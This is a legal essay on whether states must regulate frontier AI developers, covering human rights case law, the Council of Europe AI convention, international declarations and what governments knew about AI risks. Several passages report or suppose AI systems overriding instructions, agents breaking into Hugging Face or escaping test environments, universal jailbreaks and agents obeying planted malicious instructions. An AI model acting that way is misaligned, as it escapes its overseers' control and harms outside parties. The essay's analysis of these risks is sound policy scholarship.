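A state's duty towards foreigners abroad is much less settled. In Duarte Agostinho and Others v. Portugal and 32 Others (2024), six young people in Portugal complained about the greenhouse gas emissions of 33 countries. They argued that each country controlled its own emissions and therefore had some control over the applicants' lives. The Strasbourg court declared the complaint inadmissible. It held that people far away do not come within a state's jurisdiction just because its emissions might harm them, since otherwise states could owe duties to people almost anywhere in the world.

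The same reasoning would probably defeat a complaint against the United Kingdom by a person in Kenya harmed by a model trained in London, but it would not stop a person in Britain from bringing one. A safeguard built into a model during training can protect users everywhere, so foreigners may benefit from rules that a state owes only to its own residents. They benefit less from rules on deployment, which a government can limit to its own market.

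Other bodies go further. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights said in a 2017 advisory opinion that people abroad may fall within a state's jurisdiction if the state effectively controls the activity that harms them. Under General Comment 36, a state must regulate companies based in its territory where their activities have a "direct and reasonably foreseeable" impact on the right to life of people elsewhere. In 2017 the UN committee on economic, social and cultural rights took a similar view of businesses that a state can control. The Guiding Principles do not go as far, and according to their commentary, human rights law generally neither required states to regulate their companies' activities abroad nor prohibited them from doing so.

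The meaning of "direct" would be the most disputed point in AI cases. If an agent running on a developer's servers shuts down a foreign hospital on its own, the link between the developer and the harm is short. If a user abroad tricks a chatbot into giving dangerous advice and then acts on it, that link also runs through the user's own decisions.

These broader readings also have limited reach over the main home states.

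| | United States | China | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant on Civil and Political Rights | Party | Signed but not ratified | Party |
| Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights | Signed but not ratified | Party | Party |
| International human rights court open to individuals | None | None | European Court of Human Rights |

The United States maintains that the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights covers only people who are both on its territory and subject to its jurisdiction, so it does not accept the duty towards people abroad in General Comment 36. China has not ratified that covenant, but it is bound by the Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which protects the right to health. A foreign patient's best treaty argument against China might therefore rest on the right to health rather than the right to life. Neither country has accepted the jurisdiction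 of an international court where a patient could bring such a claim.

### Duties in national constitutions

German constitutional law requires the state to protect people from one another. The Federal Constitutional Court first derived this duty from the rights to life and human dignity in a 1975 judgment on abortion. It applied the duty to dangerous technology in the Kalkar decision of 1978, which concerned a planned fast breeder reactor, a nuclear reactor that produces more fuel than it uses.

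The atomic energy statute allowed a licence only if the applicant had taken the precautions required by the "state of science and technology". A lower court doubted that this vague and open standard was constitutional. The Constitutional Court upheld it precisely because its content would change as knowledge improved. Parliament could not keep rewriting the statute, but a reference to current science would raise the required level of protection without an amendment.

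The court distinguished three standards that a legislature might choose:

- Generally accepted technical rules reflect what most practitioners already do, so they tend to lag behind new methods.
- The state of technology requires the best methods that engineers have developed, even if few practitioners use them yet.
- The state of science and technology requires whatever precautions the latest science considers necessary. If engineers cannot yet provide them, the authority must refuse the licence.

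Nuclear licensing used the third standard, but the court accepted that citizens have to live with the risk that remains once experts can practically rule out serious damage. It also held that parliament may have to revisit its original decision if new developments undermine it.

A licensing statute for frontier AI could use the same technique to avoid fixing tests that will be out of date in a year. It would be harder to apply, because AI researchers disagree about how to show that a model is safe, whereas reactor engineers could calculate many kinds of failure. A regulator that read the third standard strictly might have to refuse the most capable models altogether, while a loose reading would let each developer decide what science requires.

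Germany's Constitutional Court confirmed in Neubauer (2021) that the duty to protect life and health covers climate change and extends to future generations. But the young complainants did not win on that ground, because the court held that the country's climate statute did not breach the duty. The court finds a breach only if the state has taken no measures, or if its measures are plainly unsuitable or fall far short of the goal.

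The complainants succeeded instead because the statute allowed so many emissions before 2030 that later governments might have to drastically limit people's freedom, and because it did not specify in enough detail how reductions would continue after that date. Parliament therefore had to set out the later reductions more fully. Some complainants lived in Bangladesh and Nepal, and the court left open whether Germany owed them any protection.

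The court would probably treat an AI case in Germany similarly. It might object if there were no rules at all for a grave danger, but it would be reluctant to choose between licensing, liability and mandatory testing. Neubauer's second argument is harder to apply to AI, because it depended on a limited carbon budget that one generation could use up, leaving less for the next.

By contrast, the US Supreme Court held in DeShaney v. Winnebago County (1989) that the constitutional guarantee of due process limits what government may do to people and does not generally oblige it to protect them from private violence. Social workers in Wisconsin had received repeated reports that a father was beating his four-year-old son. They recorded their suspicions but left the boy with him, and a final beating caused severe brain damage.

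The European Court of Human Rights reached the opposite result from DeShaney on comparable facts in Z and Others v. United Kingdom (2001). A local authority had known for years that four children were suffering severe neglect at home, and this knowledge made the state's inaction unlawful. The officials in DeShaney also knew, but that was not enough to create a constitutional duty. The US rule has exceptions, mainly for people the government has locked up, and many lower federal courts recognise another where officials created the danger. Allowing a company to sell a model would rarely fall under either exception.

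A person might instead rely on a statute that gives an agency responsibility for a risk. Heckler v. Chaney (1985) makes this difficult. Death row prisoners had asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against the unapproved use of drugs in lethal injections, and the agency refused. The Supreme Court held that courts should presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. An agency has to choose how to spend its staff and money, and courts are poorly placed to make that choice.

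The presumption does not apply if Congress has specified when the agency must act. The Court also left open whether it applies when an agency adopts a policy so extreme that it abandons its statutory responsibilities. In Massachusetts v. EPA (2007), the Court reviewed an agency's refusal to start making rules, rather than to enforce them, and held that the agency had not given a lawful reason for declining to regulate greenhouse gases from cars. A challenge on any of these grounds requires a statute that already covers the risk. No comprehensive federal statute on frontier AI exists, so a court would usually have little to enforce.

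The United States may still owe a duty under international law. But when the Senate approved the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1992, it declared that the treaty's main provisions were not self-executing, meaning that individuals could not rely on them in US courts without further legislation.

By contrast, a more recent case in Kenya shows that a market state's courts can press its government to regulate. In November 2026 the High Court gave the country's leaders and lawmakers until 13 May 2027 to complete national rules and a policy on AI, according to iAfrica's *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy*. A month earlier, a Senate committee had recommended waiting for the national AI policy before legislating. The draft policy would extend to foreign AI systems whose outputs people use in Kenya.

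### The UK Joint Committee's report of September 2026

The United Kingdom has accepted the Strasbourg court's case law on positive obligations but has no general statute on AI. In July 2025, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights began to examine whether existing law was enough to protect human rights. It held ten hearings and received more than 70 written submissions. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published on 14 September 2026, concluded that the law was "patchy and confused" and that the government had to introduce a dedicated AI Bill and a new regulator.

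The Committee based its case mainly on the rights to equality and non-discrimination, to privacy and data protection, and to an effective remedy. These largely correspond to Articles 14, 8 and 13 of the European Convention. The report's summary does not rely on the right to life, which was the basis of Osman and Öneryıldız. Its examples include sexual deepfakes, facial recognition in public places, the profiling of prisoners and software that flags workers for discipline without good reason. Many of these harms come from how employers or public authorities use AI, and some involve ordinary systems.

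However, the Committee traced part of the problem to developers. It found that powerful technology companies could pass liability on to the organisations that deploy their systems, even though those organisations often have fewer resources and less chance of spotting a risk. It argued that responsibility should lie with those best able to prevent the harm. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' press release for the report, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, adds that UK regulators cannot test AI systems before release or block those that pose unacceptable risks. Licensing and supervision, both on the list in Öneryıldız, are the obvious gaps in UK regulation.

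The Committee's proposals would fill both gaps. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, counted 20 recommendations and 39 conclusions. High-risk systems would need approval before anyone supplied or deployed them. Every company in the supply chain would have due diligence duties based on its role and the seriousness of the risk, and the regulator could take systems off the market. The Committee also wanted to put the AI Security Institute on a statutory footing.

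The Committee's most far-reaching proposal was to prohibit developing or supplying very powerful AI that risks widespread and very serious harm, including systems able to evade human control. The report cited artificial general intelligence and superintelligence as examples. According to Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like*, the Committee pointed to the OpenAI security incident of July 2026 as evidence that AI systems can ignore or override instructions. A ban would be much stricter than anything the Strasbourg court has required of a state. The court requires an adequate framework and normally lets the government choose the means.

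The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, told the inquiry that the privacy challenges were complex but not "insurmountable under the current legislation", according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*. This is a serious objection to the claim that current law is inadequate on privacy, where the regulator already has a detailed statute to enforce, but it has less force on the testing of frontier models, which data protection law was not written to govern. OpenAI itself has suggested that Britain replace its sector-by-sector approach with AI-specific rules and give the AI Security Institute a central role, Mondaq reports.

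The Committee cannot declare the United Kingdom in breach of the Convention, and its recommendations do not bind ministers. The government promised legislation on the most powerful models in the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out its programme for Parliament, but had not produced a bill by the time the Committee reported.

The government replied to the Committee after the two-month deadline had passed. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*, the government did not commit to an AI Bill, a statutory oversight body or a statutory basis for the AI Security Institute. It promised to keep the existing framework under review.

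In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, nevertheless warned of a tipping point at which AI could improve itself without human direction. He set up a Cabinet committee on AI and called for international agreement on guardrails, including independent checks on developers. At home, he asked companies to be transparent and offered them evaluations by the Institute.

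A person who considers the UK's regulation of frontier AI inadequate could not get a British court to order the government to introduce a bill. Section 6 of the Human Rights Act 1998 makes it unlawful for public authorities to act incompatibly with Convention rights. A failure to act usually counts too, but the section expressly excludes a failure to propose or pass primary legislation. The person would have to challenge an existing law or a particular public decision, or complain to the European Court of Human Rights and show that the lack of regulation had affected them personally.

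## How AI treaties and declarations word the duty

The duties described so far come from rulings by courts and arbitrators in disputes about smelters, naval mines and rubbish tips. Since 2023, governments have also agreed on texts about AI itself. One, a Council of Europe treaty, is meant to bind states but is not yet in force. The rest are declarations, codes and resolutions, and several set out more for developers to do than for governments.

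### The Framework Convention and private companies

The Council of Europe (2024) opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. A framework convention sets broad principles and lets each state choose how to apply them. According to Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a preparatory study gave three reasons for this form: detailed duties could be premature, more states would be willing to join a framework convention, and rigid rules might obstruct innovation.

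The treaty mainly uses the verb "shall", which normally signals a binding duty. Under Article 1, each party shall adopt or maintain measures that are "graduated and differentiated" according to the severity and probability of harm to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Article 1 does not mention a state's wealth or expertise. "Adopt or maintain" means that a party that already has adequate laws does not have to pass new ones.

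Article 3 requires a party to apply the convention to its public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other private actors, including a developer that sells its models commercially, the party must "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the convention's purpose. It can apply the convention's principles and obligations to these actors or take "other appropriate measures", and it must declare which it has chosen.

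Norway chose the first route and Ukraine the second, according to Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the Dutch government's record of the treaty. The European Union declared that it would use its AI Act to apply the convention's obligations to companies that supply or use AI systems in the EU. The United States and the United Kingdom signed without a declaration, but they can still make one when they ratify.

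The second route could require very little. Under the explanatory report published with the treaty (Council of Europe, 2024), a party must do more than acknowledge the risks, but it might not have to pass new legislation, since administrative and even voluntary measures can count. If the United States ratified, it might point to company promises such as the White House accord of September 2026. Other parties could reply that voluntary promises are not "appropriate" for a severe risk, since Article 1 ties the measures to severity. But they could not take the dispute to court under the convention, which provides only for negotiation or other peaceful means that the parties choose.

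Stoyanova found that the negotiators had lowered the level of protection, partly by regulating private actors only indirectly. But she argues that abstract wording does not necessarily weaken the obligations. This argument is more convincing for the United Kingdom than for the United States. The United Kingdom must already meet the Strasbourg court's requirements for dangerous activities, and under Article 3 it could not use the convention to reduce them. The United States is not subject to a comparable court, so vague wording would leave it much more freedom.

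### Risk management, bans and exceptions

Article 16 requires each party to have measures for identifying, assessing, preventing and mitigating the risks of AI systems. These must include monitoring and documentation and, "where appropriate", testing before a system's first use and after significant changes. According to the explanatory report, testing may involve giving independent auditors access to parts of a system. A state that had never examined what frontier models can do would have difficulty complying, because it could not identify or assess their risks.

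The convention also deals with state capacity, but as something a party must create. Under Article 26, the bodies that oversee compliance must be independent and have the necessary powers, expertise and resources. If the United Kingdom ratified the convention and gave this task to its AI Security Institute, it would probably have to give the institute legal powers too. Only the explanatory report mentions developer capacity. It allows parties to adjust requirements, especially for paperwork, to what different kinds of company can manage, which would help a start-up more than Google.

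Under Article 16, each party also "shall assess the need for a moratorium or ban" or other measures for certain uses of AI, where it considers those uses incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This duty is limited because each party decides for itself which uses are incompatible and whether a ban is the right response. A government that considered no use incompatible would have nothing further to assess under this provision.

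The paragraph also concerns uses of AI and does not mention development. The UK Joint Committee's proposed ban on developing very powerful AI would therefore go further, but Article 22 allows a party to give more protection than the convention requires. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) criticises the treaty for not specifically addressing the risk that AI could cause human extinction. The words "severity and probability" are broad enough to cover that risk, but they do not oblige a party to treat it as real.

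The exceptions matter a great deal for frontier AI:

- A party does not have to apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, whoever carries them out. It must still respect international law. A general-purpose model remains covered when people use it for other purposes.
- National defence is outside the convention altogether.
- The convention does not apply to research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

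The research exception could exclude many of the months in which a developer trains and studies a model before release. However, the convention could still cover a test in which AI agents can reach the open internet, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face in 2026, because such a test endangers outsiders. It is less clear whether the exception applies when a company uses a powerful model internally for a long time without selling it, since the model is arguably already available for use, at least to the company's employees.

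### Twenty-one signatories and one ratification

Albania became the 21st signatory on 15 June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). Signatories include the European Union, the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, but not China. In late October 2026, Overheid.nl still listed only one ratification, which the EU had deposited on 15 May.

The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU counts towards the five but not the three, because it is not a member state. None of its 27 countries has signed separately, so the missing ratifications will have to come mainly from countries such as Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. The convention enters into force on the first day of the month after three months have passed since the last ratification needed. Even if enough states ratified in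 December 2026, it would not bind them until 1 April 2027.

Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that has signed a treaty but not yet ratified it must not defeat the treaty's object and purpose, unless it has made clear that it will not ratify. A state might breach this duty by abolishing all human rights remedies for harm caused by AI, but it is very unlikely to do so just by failing to pass an AI law.

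*Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business outlet Portfolio, discusses why governments have been slow to ratify the treaty. Some need parliamentary votes or legal reviews. Ratification would also start the work of a Conference of the Parties, which could monitor governments and develop shared expectations of them. The lawyer Mujib Jimoh calls the treaty "expressive hard law" because it is binding in form but has so far served mostly to signal support. Governments get the reputational benefit when they sign, well before they have to change anything at home.

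### Declarations and codes

At a summit in England in November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, adopted the Bletchley Declaration. They acknowledged that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and affirmed that developers of frontier AI have a "particularly strong responsibility" for making their systems safe, including by testing them.

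The governments set more modest tasks for themselves. They resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, develop risk-based policies and improve the public sector's expertise, while accepting that their approaches might differ with national circumstances. The declaration treats knowledge and capacity as future aims and does not say what a government that already has both should do.

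The Seoul ministerial statement of May 2024 comes closer to describing a home state's duty. Ministers from 27 countries recognised their role in establishing frameworks for managing the risks of frontier models in their jurisdictions. They also recognised a growing role in promoting credible outside evaluations of models developed there that could pose severe risks. Their examples of severe risk included models helping non-state actors to obtain chemical or biological weapons and models evading human oversight. The United States and the United Kingdom joined the statement, but China did not. Recognising a role is weaker than accepting an obligation, but the statement is more specific than anything governments said about themselves at Bletchley.

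At the same summit, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and China's Zhipu, made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company promised to publish a safety framework, to define thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep below those thresholds. The companies also promised to devote enough resources to this work and, where appropriate, to seek their home governments' input on the thresholds. A home government can learn about the risks this way, but the commitments give it no power to overrule a threshold it considers too high.

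The G7 countries had already issued the Hiroshima code of conduct in October 2023. It sets out 11 actions for organisations that develop advanced AI, such as testing systems before release, reporting their limitations publicly, protecting model weights and sharing information about incidents with governments and others. Under the code, the effort developers put into these actions should match the risk. The G7 leaders said developers should follow the code while governments worked out more lasting rules.

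### The United Nations texts

In March 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution devoted to AI, 78/265, which the United States had drafted, without a vote. The resolution encourages member states to promote national rules and to support the testing of AI systems before deployment. Its wording is strongest on systems that are impossible to operate in compliance with human rights law, which it "calls upon" states and others to stop using. The resolution covers only non-military AI and leaves room for national priorities. A Chinese-led resolution in July 2024 dealt with capacity-building, meaning help for developing countries with skills, infrastructure and access to AI.

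In September 2024 governments agreed in the Global Digital Compact to create a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI governance. Resolution 79/325 of August 2025 set out how the two bodies would work. The panel reviews existing research and publishes assessments that are relevant to policy but do not prescribe it. The dialogue lets governments and others compare approaches, and its meetings are planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither body can impose a duty, but the panel supplies information to governments that have few experts of their own.

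The table compares the texts. Only the Framework Convention would legally bind states to address the risks posed by private AI companies.

| Instrument | Who is bound or addressed | What they must or should do | What scales it | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework Convention (2024) | States and the EU | Address companies' risks, manage risks and set up oversight | Severity and probability of harm | Treaty, not in force |
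| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | Governments and developers | Governments develop policies and expertise; developers make their systems safe | Power and potential harm of the system; national circumstances | Political |
| Seoul ministerial statement (2024) | Governments | Establish frameworks and promote outside evaluations | Severity of the risk | Political |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments (2024) | Companies that joined | Set thresholds, publish frameworks and hold back models that are too risky | Thresholds each company sets | Voluntary |
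| Hiroshima code (2023) | Developers of advanced AI | Test, secure and report on their systems | Level of risk | Voluntary |
| Resolution 78/265 (2024) | Mainly UN member states | Promote national rules and testing | National priorities and circumstances | Recommendation |
| Resolution 79/325 (2025) | UN bodies and participants | Run the scientific panel and the dialogue | Nothing specified | Sets up two bodies; no duty to regulate |

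### Can non-binding texts affect a binding duty?

One objection is that governments chose non-binding texts to avoid new obligations. A claimant who argued that the Bletchley Declaration itself requires a state to test frontier models would lose. A text's non-binding status matters, as it did when the United Kingdom relied on the voluntary status of the UN's cyber norms.

Non-binding standards can help define what reasonable care requires under a duty that is already binding, such as the duty to protect life. In its climate opinion, the ICJ included such standards among the factors that determine due diligence. Suppose a government recognised in Seoul its role in promoting outside evaluations, then did nothing for several years. In court, the Seoul statement would not prove a breach, but the government would have to explain why it had ignored a precaution it had endorsed.

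The Strasbourg court already considers international instruments that do not bind the state concerned. In Öneryıldız it cited a 1993 convention on dangerous activities that had not entered into force, and in Demir and Baykara v. Turkey (2008) it held that it could consider instruments the state had not ratified. Stoyanova expects the Framework Convention's principles to guide human rights standards. The Framework Convention could therefore influence a case against the United Kingdom even if the country never ratified it.

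Non-binding texts can also lead to binding rules. The Framework Convention's negotiators took the Hiroshima code into account and drew on the Bletchley Declaration, according to the convention's explanatory report. In environmental law, the non-binding Rio Declaration called for impact assessments in 1992, and the ICJ treated them as legally required in Pulp Mills in 2010. By then, many countries already required them in domestic law. A claim that international law requires tests of frontier models would be much weaker today, because few countries require such tests by law.

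Using the declarations as evidence of what careful governments do has another weakness. A government could reply that in 2023 and 2024 careful governments relied largely on companies' promises. This defence was reasonable then, but it becomes less convincing each year, especially for the G7 countries, which said they would develop more lasting rules. The argument also does not settle whether a binding duty exists, which the United States would probably contest in a case brought by another state.

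### Proposals for binding rules

Most proposals for new treaties set a threshold based on the computation used in training, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed these proposals and found thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. The lowest is one ten-thousandth of the 10^25 FLOP at which the EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. Some drafts add a second threshold above which only an international laboratory could develop models, and one would ban all training above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Outside estimates put several models released by 2025 above that limit.

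Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty. Above a threshold, auditors would examine a developer's models, information security and governance, and an international network of AI safety institutes could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. Under the Framework Convention, by contrast, each party decides for itself what to restrict. The proposed treaty would also depend on tests that are not yet reliable. They quote the UK's AI Security Institute as saying that evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe.

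The treaty's effect would depend on who bore the burden of proof. The researcher Luca Righetti wants tests that clearly show when a model is dangerous, so that policymakers have grounds to intervene. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil want developers to provide evidence that a model is safe. If tests were unreliable, many models of uncertain safety would be allowed under Righetti's approach but stopped under Miotti and Wasil's.

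In 2023, Trager and colleagues proposed an international AI agency that would certify states rather than companies. A certified state would have to supervise its developers properly, and other countries would refuse imports that relied on AI from uncertified states. This would make the duty to regulate a condition of trade. In 2024, the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI considered an agency with powers to monitor and enforce, but left the idea to be reconsidered if the risks became more serious. It recommended seven smaller measures, including the scientific panel and dialogue, a fund and a standards exchange.

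Demands for binding rules grew in 2026. In September, Anthony Ohemeng-Boamah, a writer on international development, argued in the *Mail & Guardian* article "The case for United Nations leadership on AI" that African and other governments without frontier laboratories should press for compulsory reporting of serious incidents, shared safety tests and independent evaluators. He also wanted governments to test emergency measures, such as suspending a system, before they need them. In September 2025, scientists and politicians had used the Global Call for AI Red Lines to ask governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do.

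The United States is the most open opponent of international control over AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, told the UN in September 2025 that his government rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. In February 2026 the United States and Paraguay voted against appointing the members of the UN's scientific panel, while 117 countries supported the appointments. As Ohemeng-Boamah notes, the US government also rejected "overly burdensome regulation" in a June executive order, and it fears that binding limits would hold back US companies while Chinese ones advance.

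China has been friendlier to international institutions and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025, but Ohemeng-Boamah argues that China has strategic reasons to resist rules that others write. Some critics in the technology industry suspect that leading developers want regulation because it would keep smaller competitors out.

Ohemeng-Boamah thinks that mistrust between the two powers makes internationally verified standards more necessary. He is probably right about the need, but the same mistrust makes both countries reluctant to let outsiders examine their most valuable laboratories, which verification would require. Compulsory incident reporting would be less intrusive, because a government could report what had gone wrong and how it had responded without handing over a model or giving a foreign inspector the power to stop its development.

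## What a state knows or ought to know

Courts do not blame a state for failing to prevent a danger that nobody could have known about. They ask what its officials knew, when they knew it, and what they should have found out, so an unread report can still count against a government. By late 2026, hardly any government could claim it had never heard that frontier AI might be dangerous. There is much less evidence about which governments knew of a particular model or a particular company's mistakes.

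### Three ministers

Actual knowledge is what state organs knew. Constructive knowledge is what they ought to have known, and the law treats them as if they had known it. Wilful ignorance means suspecting a danger and deliberately avoiding proof of it.

Suppose that in three countries a new model has given testers working instructions for growing a dangerous virus.

- Minister Alba's chief scientist briefs her on the result. She has actual knowledge, and so does her state. If she loses the next election, her successor cannot claim that the state knew nothing, because the briefing note is still in the files.
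- Nobody briefs Minister Berg. A panel of scientists that her government helped to appoint published the result two months ago, but nobody in her ministry read it. Her state probably has constructive knowledge. If the government's own testing institute had published it, the state would have actual knowledge, whatever Berg had read.
- Minister Cruz hears that an early test looks worrying and closes the testing office before the final results arrive. This is wilful ignorance. If she had closed the office only to save money, and suspected nothing, it would not be. Her state could still have constructive knowledge if a reasonable government would have kept somebody doing the work.

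A claimant would find it hard to prove why Cruz closed the office, but will rarely need to. In Osman, the case about the London schoolteacher, the British government argued that failing to notice a risk to life should breach the state's duty only if it amounted to gross negligence or wilful disregard. The European Court of Human Rights rejected this as too rigid and held it was enough that the authorities ought to have known. Cruz's motive would matter more under a rule that requires actual knowledge, such as the rule against helping another state to break international law.

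### When knowledge begins

Albania maintained that it had known nothing about the mines that two British destroyers hit in October 1946. In *The Corfu Channel Case* (1949), the International Court of Justice had no direct proof that it knew. Britain produced a witness who said he had seen mines being loaded onto two Yugoslav ships, but the Court did not find his testimony decisive.

The Court refused to presume that a state knows everything that happens in its waters just because it controls them, and held that control alone does not shift the burden of proof. But a state asked for an explanation cannot simply plead ignorance, and may have to describe, "up to a certain point", how it used its means of inquiry. Because a state's exclusive control over its territory makes it hard for outsiders to collect direct proof, the Court allowed the injured state to rely more freely on circumstantial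 evidence, provided the inferences left no room for reasonable doubt.

Several facts counted against Albania:

- It had watched the channel closely since at least May 1946, and had even fired towards passing ships.
- The nearest mine was only 500 metres from the coast, and laying the field would have taken at least two hours. Experts appointed by the Court had a blacked-out ship sail past a lookout point on a moonless night, and observers saw and heard it clearly.
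- After the British found the minefield, Albania protested about their minesweeping but not about the mines.
- Greece set up a commission of inquiry immediately, while Albania did not investigate at all.

The Court concluded that nobody could have laid the mines without Albania's knowledge. It therefore inferred actual knowledge, although lawyers sometimes cite the case for constructive knowledge. In *Dissenting opinion by Judge Krylov*, the Soviet judge doubted that such indirect evidence could ever establish one state's responsibility to another.

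The time available also affected what Albania had to do. If somebody had laid the mines the night before, a general notice to shipping might have been impossible. But an Albanian lookout reported the British ships almost two hours before the first explosion, which left enough time to warn them. Similarly, if a government learned of an attack by runaway AI agents only after it had started, it would be too late to require tests, but the government could still contact the victims and order the developer to shut the agents down.

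The International Court of Justice considered constructive knowledge more directly in *Bosnia and Herzegovina v. Serbia and Montenegro* (2007), a case about the massacre of Bosnian Muslims at Srebrenica in July 1995. It held that a state must act to prevent genocide as soon as it learns, or "should normally have learned", of a serious risk (para. 431). The state does not have to be certain that genocide will occur, but it breaches the duty only if genocide takes place.

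The Court held that Serbia had breached its duty to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica but was not complicit in it. Complicity requires full knowledge, and nobody had shown that Serbia's leaders knew of the decision to kill the men of Srebrenica. Serbia breached the duty to prevent because it had influence over the killers and its leaders could hardly have been unaware of a serious risk once Bosnian Serb forces had decided to take the town. They knew about the hatred in the region, and the European Union's negotiator, Carl Bildt, had told President Slobodan Milošević of his serious concern. A US general later testified that Milošević had admitted warning the Bosnian Serb commander "not to do this".

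A foreign official's warning can therefore help put a state on notice, even if the state disputes it. This reasoning applies to AI only by analogy, because the Court confined it to the Genocide Convention and expressly declined to set a rule for every duty to prevent harm.

In Osman, the Strasbourg court asked what the police "knew or ought to have known at the time", and tried to avoid hindsight as it reviewed the events. The boy's school had told the police about the teacher's obsession in the spring of 1987, but had not suggested that he might kill anyone. A psychiatrist examined the teacher three times and found no mental illness, so the court did not expect police officers to recognise a danger that a specialist had missed. The later vandalism at the family's home was not life-threatening, and no evidence linked the teacher to it. His alleged threat to imitate a recent mass shooting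 seemed more likely to be aimed at the deputy headmaster.

The family also complained that the police had not kept proper records. The court answered that any such lapse had not prevented the police from recognising a real threat earlier. A failure to look therefore creates constructive knowledge of a risk only if looking would have revealed it.

Independent evaluators of AI models play a role closely parallel to that of the psychiatrist in Osman. If competent evaluators test a model and find no dangerous ability, a government can reasonably rely on their opinion, even if it later turns out to be wrong. The government would have less protection if the developer had designed the tests and nobody in government had asked how they worked.

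### How specific the knowledge must be

A minister who has read that frontier AI can be dangerous still knows very little about any particular model. She may not know that a model can plan an attack on a power grid, or that its developer has secured its servers poorly. How much she can be required to do depends on which of these facts she knows.

**Frontier models in general can be dangerous.** Knowing this is enough to support a duty to make rules and find out more, like the duty in Öneryıldız, the rubbish tip case. A government that knows it should at least have somebody responsible for frontier AI and some means of examining it. But a regulator can't tell from a general warning which model to restrict, and the warning would not satisfy the Osman test of a real and immediate risk to an identified person.

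When a state knows or ought to know that a particular model has an ability that could be used to cause harm, it should find out who can use the model, what safeguards the developer has added, and whether they work. It may also need to impose conditions. The ability alone does not prove that harm is coming. A pharmacy also contains enough poison to kill many people, and a careful government regulates its locks and prescriptions without closing it. The ability is a much greater concern, however, if the developer intends to publish the model's weights, because it would then give up control of the model.

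Knowledge that one company's controls are failing is the strongest basis for a state's duty to act against that developer. A government that knows a company's agents keep escaping from their test environment has notice of a serious risk, even if it cannot say where they will go next. It should investigate promptly and, if necessary, have the company stop the tests. It may also have to warn possible victims, as Albania should have warned ships about the mines in the Corfu Channel.

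The necessary facts may be scattered among organs of the same state. A security agency might know that a model can break into banks, while a labour inspector has heard from an employee that the developer's access controls do not work. It is not settled whether a court would attribute their combined knowledge to the state, but the state would probably have to explain why it had no way of passing on such warnings.

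### What governments heard in 2025 and 2026

The International AI Safety Report 2026, published in February, is a research review by more than 100 experts, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers for it. The report noted that several developers had released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The countries that nominated advisers therefore had notice of this general danger. The United States had supported the first edition but, according to press reports, declined to support this one. A government that disagrees with a report can still know what it says, and its position would be stronger if it could show why it disagreed.

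The UN Panel's July report reached more countries. António Guterres told the Security Council on 24 November that the Panel gives all of them the same evidence to work from, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). This is a good argument that even a country without a single AI evaluator has constructive knowledge of the general risk, but it does not show that such a country knows what any particular model can do.

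Developers have published more specific warnings in system cards, which describe a model's abilities, tests and safeguards. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter security and deployment rules because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training to make or obtain chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. In July OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry. It called this a precaution and said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice to cause severe biological harm.

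The dates of the developers' disclosures matter more here than the age of the models. By the summer of 2025, two leading US developers had said on their websites, where the government could read it, that they could not rule out a grave danger from named products. "Could not rule out" is weaker than the "serious risk" in the Srebrenica case, but it is a good reason for a home state to ask to see the tests. A small market state has less reason to study every foreign system card, particularly if it lacks the staff, but it should probably read those for models that its own hospitals or ministries use.

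The UK's AI Security Institute is part of a government department, so the United Kingdom has actual knowledge of what the Institute finds. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the Institute reported finding universal jailbreaks, methods that get past a model's safeguards across a wide range of harmful requests, in every system it had tested, although the work needed to find them had increased sharply for some models. The British government therefore knows that some models have dangerous abilities and that safeguards can fail. It knows less about models the Institute has not tested, such as Claude Mythos 5.1.

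The United States has a similar body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In September 2025 it reported that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than the US frontier models it tested to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker. The US government thus has specific knowledge about a foreign developer, and China has at least public notice of the claim. The sensible response for China would be to repeat the test, even though it could reasonably suspect a rival's motives.

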